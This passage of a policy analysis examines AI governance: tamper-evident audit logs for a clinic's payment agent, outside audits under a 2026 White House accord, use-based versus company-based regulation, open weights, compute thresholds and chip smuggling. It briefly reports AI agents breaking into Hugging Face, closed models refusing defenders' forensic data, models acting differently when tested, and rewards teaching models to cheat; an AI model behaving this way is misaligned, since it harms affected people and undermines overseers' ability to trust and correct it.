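These rules apply whether a person or an agent does the work. MiFIR requires something like an agent identity, because an investment firm that reports a trade to its regulator must identify the person or computer algorithm responsible for the decision. To prevent undetected tampering, the American broker rule requires firms that keep electronic records either to store them in a form nobody can overwrite or to keep a time-stamped trail from which an inspector can recreate the original. Article 12 contains no comparable requirement.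 EU rules on algorithmic trading also require firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, much as the clinic should be able to revoke its agent's access. Regulators of agents could borrow a good deal from finance, where firms have used software to trade with other people's money for decades.

### One entry for the clinic's agent

On Tuesday, 1 December, the agent paid the laboratory's invoice of 140 euros. A useful entry for that payment might look like this.

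| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry number and time | 48,213; 1 December 2026, 10:42:07 UTC |
| Agent | Clinic agent 01; program version 3.2; code identifying the exact weights file |
| Authority | Delegated by the office manager on 2 November; expires 31 January |
| Reason for the task | Email from the laboratory, message 7719, with invoice 2291 attached |
| Information used | Invoice 2291; list of approved payees, version of 30 November |
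| Action requested | Pay 140.00 euros to the account ending 4417 |
| Checks | Account on approved list; payment under 200 euros; 310 of 500 euros used today, including this payment |
| Approval | None required |
| Result | Bank accepted the payment; bank reference recorded |
| Link to previous entry | Code calculated from entry 48,212 |

Suppose the laboratory complains a week later that it never received the money, and the account ending 4417 belongs to a fraudster. The agent kept to its limits, because the account was on the approved list. The clinic can find out how the account got there only if the log also records changes to the permissions. If the office manager added the account on 30 November after a fake email about new bank details, the fraudster deceived her before the agent acted. If nobody added it, the software firm's program either changed the list or failed to check it properly.

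The agent program should write the log entry from the request it sent and the reply it received, because a model asked afterwards why it paid the invoice may give a plausible but wrong explanation. The entry refers to the laboratory's email by number instead of copying it. This matters more for messages from patients, because a log containing their full text would be a second set of medical records that the clinic would have to protect.

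The last field makes tampering easier to detect. It holds a short code that the program calculates from the whole previous entry, so if someone later changed 140 euros to 410, the code would no longer match. The software firm could still rewrite every entry and recalculate all the codes. But if it sent the newest code to the clinic each evening, a rewritten log wouldn't match the codes the clinic already held. Even then, an action the program never recorded would leave no gap in the sequence, so the clinic would have to compare the log with the bank's statement to find it.

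### The outside audits in the White House accord

The clinic can check its one agent against a bank statement, but outsiders have no comparable record for the many agents that the largest AI developers run on their own computers. In the voluntary accord of 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) promised some outside checking. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord is one page long and that the president called the approach "self-policing".

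The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, partly to ensure that they don't hack or enter systems "in unintended ways". An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator will independently assess it. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

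CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates the White House announced on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committees meet by then. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies settle the standards to audit against.

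The published commitments don't list the records an auditor may see, but an auditor can't judge whether monitoring works from the company's reports alone. Suppose a company runs software that should stop its agents from connecting to outside computers, and the software raised 40 alerts in a month. The auditor could use the alerts to check how staff responded. To find what the software missed, the auditor would need the raw record of all the agents' connections and would have to search at least a sample of it. The auditor would also need a second record, perhaps from the network equipment, to check that the first was complete. Because the commitment covers training too, this access would have to include models the company hasn't released and may regard as its most valuable secrets.

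Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Two companies could both report successful audits after very different examinations. Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* of a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may do this work, but the question is fair.

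Under British company law, a financial auditor may demand a company's books at any time, and anyone who knowingly gives the auditor misleading information commits a crime. The accord gives its auditors no such right of access, so they will depend on what each company agrees to allow.

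## The case for regulating use and leaving the components alone

A clinic might run its booking agent on an open-weight model, and a fraudster could use the same model to forge a letter from a laboratory to get the clinic to pay the wrong account. The weights are identical, so a rule about them cannot forbid the forged letter without also forbidding the agent's letters. Fraud law can forbid only the forged letter because it applies to what a person does with it.

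Critics of component rules often start from cases like this but want different alternatives. Some want rules on how people use AI, others want rules on the large companies that develop it, and a third group mainly wants governments to leave open-weight models alone. Most of these critics still accept control of some component.

### Rules on use

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) points out that no single law governs how manufacturers build computers, but a person who commits a crime with one is liable. His essay appeared on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), argues that if the law makes the creators of general-purpose tools liable for what others do with them, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to create such tools. He would instead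 regulate high-risk applications in fields such as health care and criminal justice.

Licensing models could have a similar effect. Brookings, an American think tank, compares it to licensing radio spectrum, where a license is a "golden ticket" for the companies that get one. Meanwhile, people would keep using smaller open models that are good enough for many purposes. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects to certifying agents before release, because regulators would have to foresee every tool an agent might use, including tools that don't exist yet. It proposes evaluating agents continuously in real use, much as governments regulate driving or the practice of medicine.

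Some of the law this approach needs already exists. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. A program that looks for tumours in scans can qualify, while the same model summarising letters would not. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the FDA asks makers in its guidance to submit a risk assessment, test results and cybersecurity information before sale, and its rules then require them to handle complaints, correct faults and report problems.

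American lenders that refuse someone a loan must give the specific reasons, so they can't safely rely on a model whose decisions they can't explain. The law therefore affects which models lenders choose, even though it contains no rules about models.

Laws against employment discrimination are decades older than software that ranks CVs. Curl and Rozenshtein note that Illinois has added a law on discriminatory AI in hiring and that California has issued regulations on automated employment systems. Even these narrow rules are hard to write, because researchers have at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which conflict. For example, a tool whose scores predict job performance equally well for men and women may still wrongly reject good candidates of one sex more often.

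Most American state bills on AI already leave development alone, according to a review by the International Center for Law & Economics.

Rules on use, however, affect law-abiding people first. Regulators can easily contact a hospital or a bank, but a foreign intelligence service or an anonymous criminal will not respond to them. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that ordinary enforcement needs an identifiable defendant within the court's reach. Where there is none, they see more value in controlling chips, which have few suppliers.

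Regulating use can also place a heavy burden on law-abiding users. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, discuss HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators were considering until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments for AI that made decisions affecting access to jobs, loans and other services, and it defined "decision" very broadly. A firm that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, because the algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Better drafting could avoid that result, but any rule on use has to cover far more organisations than a rule on developers.

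Officials also can't see a use until it starts. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some faults, such as a tendency to deceive, may arise during training, and that users can do little to detect them. Compensation may come too late or not at all. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that voters can't undo an election, and that people with small losses may never find it worth suing. No court could make someone who released a deadly virus compensate thousands of families.

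Supporters of use-based rules can answer part of this. The FDA's requirements show that a rule on use can apply before the use begins. Rules on weights don't stop criminals either once someone has published the weights. Curl and Rozenshtein, who take no side between the approaches, recommend strengthening defenses where possible, for example by using AI to find and repair software flaws, because such defenses work even when the attacker is unknown. These answers are weakest for a biological attack, because the defenses would have to be in place before anyone knew which pathogen was coming.

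Regulating use would also mean regulating some of the components. Continuous evaluation requires records of what agents did, and stopping a harmful use often means withdrawing an agent's permissions. A regulator of use could leave chips and weights alone but would struggle to work without audit logs.

### Rules on the company

Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose putting the main duties on the developer as an organisation. Their proposal covers only frontier AI, the most capable systems. They argue that the large companies behind these systems change much more slowly than the models, so a law aimed at the companies will stay up to date longer.

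A law about the properties of models would not cover risks that don't come from a model. For example, a foreign spy might steal an important algorithm that the developer guarded badly, an unvetted employee might sabotage the developer's safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent both.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug makers. A pill rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so approving each drug makes sense. A safe financial product can quickly become risky if the bank's controls fail, so regulators supervise the bank. An AI service is like the bank's product because its safety depends on how the developer monitors it, protects it and responds to new attacks.

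Placing duties on companies also avoids having to define when a model is new, which is difficult because developers constantly adjust the weights and the software around them. Instead of reporting on every new model, a company could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and also before any step likely to increase the risk substantially. The law should apply before a developer finds a dangerous ability, because otherwise developers would have a reason not to look.

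One sample rule would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. The proposal leaves open what the duties should be, with options ranging from publishing information to inspections like those at nuclear power plants.

Three American states now use a company's size together with a model threshold. Under the California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers that pass the compute threshold but not the revenue test must still publish basic information when they release such a model and report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Larger developers must also follow a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using the models inside the company. This last duty is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan had in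 mind, because it applies even if the company never sells the model.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Adopted; amended version takes effect 1 January 2027 | Adopted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028 |
| Company test for the main duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
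| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

New York's original act covered companies that spent more than $5 million on computing power for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. They also gave the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

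California legislators raised the state's figure from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, in response to opposition, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Illinois has since become the first state to adopt yearly audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). DLA Piper (2026) says the auditor must get access to all necessary materials, a right that the White House accord doesn't give its auditors. A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license organisations to audit large developers.

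Revenue is easy to check, though it is a poor measure of a young developer. A laboratory that raised $3 billion from investors, spent $2 billion of it on training and sold nothing would escape the heavier duties in all three states, but the sample rule's spending test would cover it.

Companies might also split themselves up to stay under a threshold. SB 53 counts affiliates for this reason, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few large developers. They admit that they have no "very good answer" for a world in which dangerous models from smaller companies are common. They write that strict limits on possessing powerful models might then be necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. California's legislators foresaw the same problem, and SB 53 requires a state agency to review the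 law's definitions every year.

Company-based regulation doesn't leave the components alone. All three state laws use training compute to decide which developers they cover, and SB 53 also deals with the security of unreleased weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider combining a model threshold with company duties a sensible intermediate step.

### Open weights

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that it approached the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The White House accused Moonshot of distillation, in this case training K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable, and the Treasury Secretary said Chinese companies that did this might face sanctions. Moonshot had denied using distillation in this way. On 22 July nearly 200 startups asked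 the administration not to ban American access to Chinese open-weight models.

Two days later Nvidia's chief executive shared a letter from 25 companies and organisations, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. By 3 August more than 270 had signed, including Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the full text. The signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools. They also ask officials not to confuse ordinary distillation with unlawful copying from closed models. Many of them would profit from these policies, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Meta publishes weights. Google and OpenAI have less obvious reasons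 to sign, because they earn much of their AI revenue from closed models.

The letter argues that open weights let outsiders find faults. A researcher who has the weights can examine the model's internal calculations and repeat a test on exactly the same version, whereas a customer with remote access sees only the answers of a model that the developer may change at any time. Outsiders still can't examine the model fully if the developer keeps the training data secret, as most do.

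Open weights also make it easier to change suppliers. If several cloud companies can run the same model, the clinic's software firm can move to a cheaper provider without rebuilding its agent.

Downloaded weights also protect users from sudden government decisions. Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to its best models overnight in June 2026, but a government order can't switch off a copy on a customer's own server. That protection doesn't extend to future versions. China's draft export catalogue may require developers to get a license before publishing their largest models, and American sanctions could stop companies from dealing with a Chinese developer.

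Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, develops this point for countries that can't train their own frontier models. He cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered the chips AI needs. If governments restrict open weights without offering a supervised alternative, he expects people to turn to unofficial tools, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation. Officials would then see less of what people do with AI. His evidence comes mainly from chip smuggling and from employees who use forbidden chatbots, which makes the prediction plausible but doesn't show what a restriction on weights would do.

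He also doubts that keeping weights closed protects the guardrails. In one experiment he cites, researchers removed many of the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI can screen fine-tuning requests or stop offering the service, while a developer has no such control over a model that people have already downloaded.

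Gomes would put the controls in the chips. New chips would keep signed records of large training runs and check in regularly with an oversight body, which could limit the capabilities of chips that didn't. The most capable models would run only on approved machines. Gomes therefore argues against restricting weights and for regulating compute. Limiting models to approved machines is hard to reconcile with openness, since it gives users much less independence than letting them run the models anywhere.

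Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied to the industry letter on 27 July. He wrote that his company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals or foreign armies. He agreed that open weights increase competition and customers' control, but not that they necessarily help defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might let someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

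Recent evidence from cybersecurity supports the signatories. ComplexDiscovery reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack because leading American closed models had refused to process the forensic data. The closed models' safeguards couldn't distinguish the defender from an attacker. The incident doesn't answer Amodei's point about biology, where a defender needs laboratories and factories as well as a model.

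The signatories accept legal action against unlawful copying from closed models, and protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants stricter controls on chip sales to China, and mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, only invites developers to give the US government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, so compulsory testing would probably need an act of Congress.

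## Whether training compute identifies the models that need regulating

To require tests of every sufficiently capable model, as Amodei wants, officials have to know which models those are. Several laws identify them by the number of operations used to train them. A developer knows this number roughly before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

| Law | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status |
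|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | A presumption of systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Basic disclosure and incident reports, plus a safety framework for the largest companies | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Published safety protocols for the largest companies | Adopted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
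| China's Announcement No. 48 | At least 10^26, or either of two other tests | A license to export the model's core technology | Draft |

In exceptional cases, a provider can rebut the EU's presumption by showing that its model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its test results, size and number of users. California's SB 53 has neither option, so training compute determines whether a model is covered.

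New York adopted California's definition in amendments that the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### How to count operations

A developer can estimate the number of training operations from its chips and their running time. For example, 10,000 H100s running for 60 days at 40 percent of their top speed for 16-bit numbers perform about 2 × 10^25 operations.

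The developer can also estimate training compute from the model's size and the amount of training text. For each token of that text, the software performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. A model that uses 200 billion parameters per token and trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore also needs about 2 × 10^25 operations. Such a model could have two trillion parameters and use only a tenth of them for each token. If it used all of them, the same training would take ten times as many operations and cross the American thresholds.

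The laws differ on which computing counts toward a model's training total. The AI Act's preamble counts all computing meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. California's law counts the original run plus the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws. California's law doesn't mention synthetic data, and neither law's list mentions the experiments the developer ran to learn how to train the model.

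### Capable models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). His colleague Sam McCandlish said that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing used to train Claude (ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*). The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on LessWrong. A reply there points out that "most" does not rule out that the largest models, such as Fable, exceeded 10^26 operations.

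The performance of Chinese models also suggests that a threshold of 10^26 operations is too high. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, although the largest Chinese training runs had used only about 2 × 10^25 operations, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI that ChinaTalk cites. If these outside estimates are right, K3 could have crossed the EU's threshold but not California's or New York's.

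McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. This claim is harder to check, because OpenAI's models were responsible and he acknowledged that Anthropic doesn't know how much computing other developers use.

### How fast the count falls

Better methods reduce the number of operations needed to train a model to a given ability. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the operations needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate of a threefold reduction each year.

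Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at sixfold. They put 179 models on one scale of ability, based on their scores in 38 standard tests. They then assumed that a model's ability C depends on its training operations F:

C = k log F + b

In this equation, k is how much ability rises with extra computing, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. With k fixed, they calculated b for each leading model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The operations needed to reach a given ability therefore fall each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

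The factor is very uncertain, and the researchers' full range is 1 to 50. The two older Llama families give factors of four and five, while Llama 3.1 gives twenty, a result the researchers distrust. The table shows how many operations it would take to match a model that needs 10^26 today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
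| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Twentyfold | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell sixfold each year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months. The November rule on overseas data centers would also become much less effective. A restricted company with 757 H100s would need five to ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but two years from now it could train an equally capable model in two to four months.

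The calculation assumes that efficiency improves at a steady rate and equally for small and large training runs, which Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test. It also assumes that the developer knows the latest methods. Many of these are trade secrets, and a company without them would need more operations than the table shows. Progress hasn't been steady, either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI ability has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

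Whether a falling count is a problem depends on the law's purpose. If lawmakers worry about a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, the threshold has to fall as methods improve. If they only want to watch the strongest models at any given time, a fixed threshold could work for longer, provided that leading developers keep making their training runs larger. Anthropic's disclosure complicates both aims.

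### What the count leaves out

A developer can get more ability from a finished model by spending more computing on each answer. The model might reason at greater length, or write a hundred answers and keep the best. None of the four thresholds counts this extra computing. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can reason at length or try repeatedly. The extra computing has to be paid for with every answer, which would be expensive for a company with millions of users but not for someone who needs one working cyberattack.

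Ansari would therefore add monitoring, verification and limits at the point of use, and finds that the basic technology for 15 of 20 such mechanisms is already in commercial use. Most of the mechanisms depend on an honest operator, and Ansari rates none as adequate against a powerful state that runs the model itself.

Distillation is another way to stay under a threshold, because the count excludes the training of the stronger model whose answers the new model learned from. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate for this reason. New York's original act covered developers that spent at least $5 million distilling a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amendments removed that provision, as Cooley notes, so a distilled model now counts in New York only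 if its own training passes 10^26 operations.

Fine-tuning creates a similar gap when someone other than the original developer does it. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train and uses another 10^24 to teach it to find software flaws. In the EU, Commission guidelines treat the company as the provider of a new model, as a rule of thumb, only if it uses more than a third of the original count, here about 6.7 × 10^24. In California, a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations, so the company wouldn't qualify even if the original model had crossed that threshold. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, according to the California State Assembly. That is also far more than most harmful modifications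 need.

Some of these gaps are deliberate. If every firm that adapted a large model inherited its developer's duties, a startup that spent a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning would have to write a plan for preventing catastrophes.

### The case for keeping a threshold

Supporters of training compute thresholds want a cheap first filter for deciding which developers officials should look at, and Ansari accepts thresholds in that role. Testing every model for dangerous abilities would be expensive, and most models have none. Few supporters think that training compute measures danger.

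More training compute also still increases a model's ability. With k at 0.168, ten times as many operations raise a model's score by about 0.39 units. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier models improve by 0.55 units a year, so a tenfold increase equals about eight months of progress. That is a reason to take operation counts seriously, but it also means that a model trained with just under 10^25 operations may be only about eight months behind one trained with just under 10^26.

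Supporters also point out that governments can move a threshold. The European Commission can change the EU's figure to reflect better algorithms without a new act of the Parliament and Council. California gave up some of this flexibility when legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers SB 53 covers and replaced it with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology (California Assembly, 2025). The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law covers it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Counting operations does well on the first two criteria and badly on the third, since outsiders overestimated the compute used in Anthropic's training runs.

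Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish thinks this would affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. In October, David Sacks, the former White House adviser, objected to the same figure in a draft federal bill that he attributed to Anthropic. He said the figure would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). A company-size test would exempt most startups for now, but Sacks is right about the longer run if the threshold stays fixed while computing gets cheaper.

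Lowering the threshold every year also has a limit. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year for four years, an ability that now takes 10^25 operations to train would take about 8 × 10^21, which one H100 could perform in less than eight months. No regulator could monitor everyone who owns a single chip. A threshold can therefore give regulators time to prepare for a dangerous ability, but probably can't keep it under control permanently.

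Finally, officials can combine the compute count with tests of what a model can do. Kaplan favours testing models for general ability and for whether they can evade monitoring, tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, and placing outside auditors inside companies. Capability tests would catch a distilled or fine-tuned model that the count misses. But models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently, so a good result is less reassuring than it used to be.

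### Other things to measure

The Chinese draft adds a parameter count, which anyone can check for an open-weight model by examining the file. However, the count gives no information about training. A useless file of two trillion random numbers would meet the test, and a distilled model could be dangerous even if it were much too small to meet it.

The draft's ranking test comes closer to measuring ability, but rankings vary with the tests used. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than expected on a coding test and worse than expected on one involving images, so the choice of tests could decide which models make the top ten. The ten best models in their data were also within 0.2 units of one another, or about four months of progress. And because the list always has ten models, it could leave out an eleventh that is more dangerous than last year's first.

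In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss as a measure instead. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki wants developers to agree on levels of loss that they won't go below until they can better understand and monitor their models. Better methods reduce the loss as well as the number of operations, so a limit on loss would go out of date more slowly than a limit on operations. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a staff member of the evaluator METR who, speaking personally, considers loss a much better measure than compute alone.

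Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcoming the disclosure but objecting that pretraining loss ignores reinforcement learning. He compared the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on a version of Epoch's index that Anthropic uses internally.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
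| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warned that limiting pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. Another problem with using loss as a legal standard is that each developer measures it on different text. Pachocki acknowledges this problem and that loss doesn't account for training after pretraining.

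### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be a list of recent models with the actual number of operations used to train each one and their results on the same tests of dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to make a pathogen. If nearly all the models that did well on those tests were above a compute threshold, its critics would have to concede that it works as a filter. If models below the threshold regularly did as well as those above it, its defenders would have to lower or abandon it.

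Anthropic's disclosure is nearly conclusive evidence against using a threshold of 10^26 training operations alone to identify the models that need regulating, since models below it advanced the frontier in 2026. Whether the same is true of the EU's 10^25 threshold is still an open question, because Anthropic hasn't disclosed how far below 10^26 its models were. A leading model trained with, say, 8 × 10^24 operations would be strong evidence against the EU's threshold too.

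The European Commission could collect some of this evidence. Providers of closed general-purpose models have to document their training compute even below the threshold, and the AI Office can ask to see it. Providers of openly licensed models below the threshold are exempt. Anyone can test those models, but their training compute would still be an estimate.

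## Whether chips and weights can be kept from barred users

A rule can cover the right chips or models and still fail to keep them from the people it is meant to exclude. Suppose a Chinese developer wants 10,000 Nvidia chips that it is barred from buying. A strong control might stop it from ever getting them, while a weaker one might make it wait a year or let it buy them from a smuggler next week at twice the price.

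People who argue about whether controls work often fail to distinguish these outcomes. A year's delay helps a government that wants time to repair its software before hostile hackers get a stronger model, but not one that wants to keep the model from a foreign army permanently. Doubling the price of chips hardly affects a rich company that needs 300, but it may amount to a ban for a company that needs 100,000.

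### Smuggled chips

The fullest public estimate of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents brought into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (An H100-equivalent is however many chips match one H100 in 8-bit operations per second.)

The researchers estimated this figure in two ways. One starts with chips that leave the legal supply chain. Indictments and press investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or disappeared. The researchers lowered that number to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected cases. They guess that a quarter of the trade is detected, but consider anything from 10 to 80 percent possible. For example, if known cases had put 200,000 chips in China, the true total would be 800,000 at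 a detection rate of 25 percent, but only 250,000 at 80 percent.

The other estimate starts with dealers inside China, where selling the banned chips is legal and sellers advertise online. The researchers multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For example, 75 dealers selling 1,500 chips each would account for about 112,000. They then added the chips that large buyers import for themselves. This gave a median of about 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the method based on diversion.

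Two alleged cases make up almost 90 percent of the known diversion. The US Justice Department charged several employees of Supermicro, a server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company, though the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. In the other case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing processors may not be in China, and courts have yet to test most of the allegations.

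Two other estimates are similar but add little independent support. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. It also estimated that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips during 2024. A ChinaTalk analyst later built on that figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI modelled its own count of dealers on CNAS's.

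Customs records are a better check on smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, but so could differences in how the two countries classify goods.

The controls drove buyers to smugglers and raised prices, with resellers charging roughly one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. When Washington required licenses for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, the Financial Times reported more than $1 billion of smuggling in about three months. Demand on the gray market seemed to fall after the government eased the requirement. This fits Gomes's argument that restrictions can move activity out of sight. He also cites a network, broken up by the Justice Department in 2025,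 that had used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million of Nvidia chips.

Smuggling on this scale shows that the controls did not prevent access. But the 660,000 chips made up about a third of China's computing power and only 3 percent of the world's, so China had roughly two million H100-equivalents out of some 22 million worldwide. Chinese companies also spend less on data centers than American ones, so the controls do not account for the whole gap in computing power.

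### Chips bought or rented abroad

A Chinese company can use American chips without bringing them into China. Some may have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries in the year before 31 May 2026, when BIS reminded exporters that such sales need a license. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) repeats an estimate of "hundreds of thousands" of chips from one unnamed Reuters source. Nvidia said it had already known of the requirement from a letter. The reminder could stop new purchases, but it could not reverse those already made.

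Renting chips abroad was simpler than smuggling them, and it was generally legal until the November rule. Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training models in Southeast Asian data centers, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Epoch AI left rented chips out of its smuggling estimate, and any count of the chips inside China understates what Chinese developers could use. Firm figures for rented chips are scarce, so nobody can say with much confidence how much computing power the November rule will take away.

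### What Chinese developers still lack

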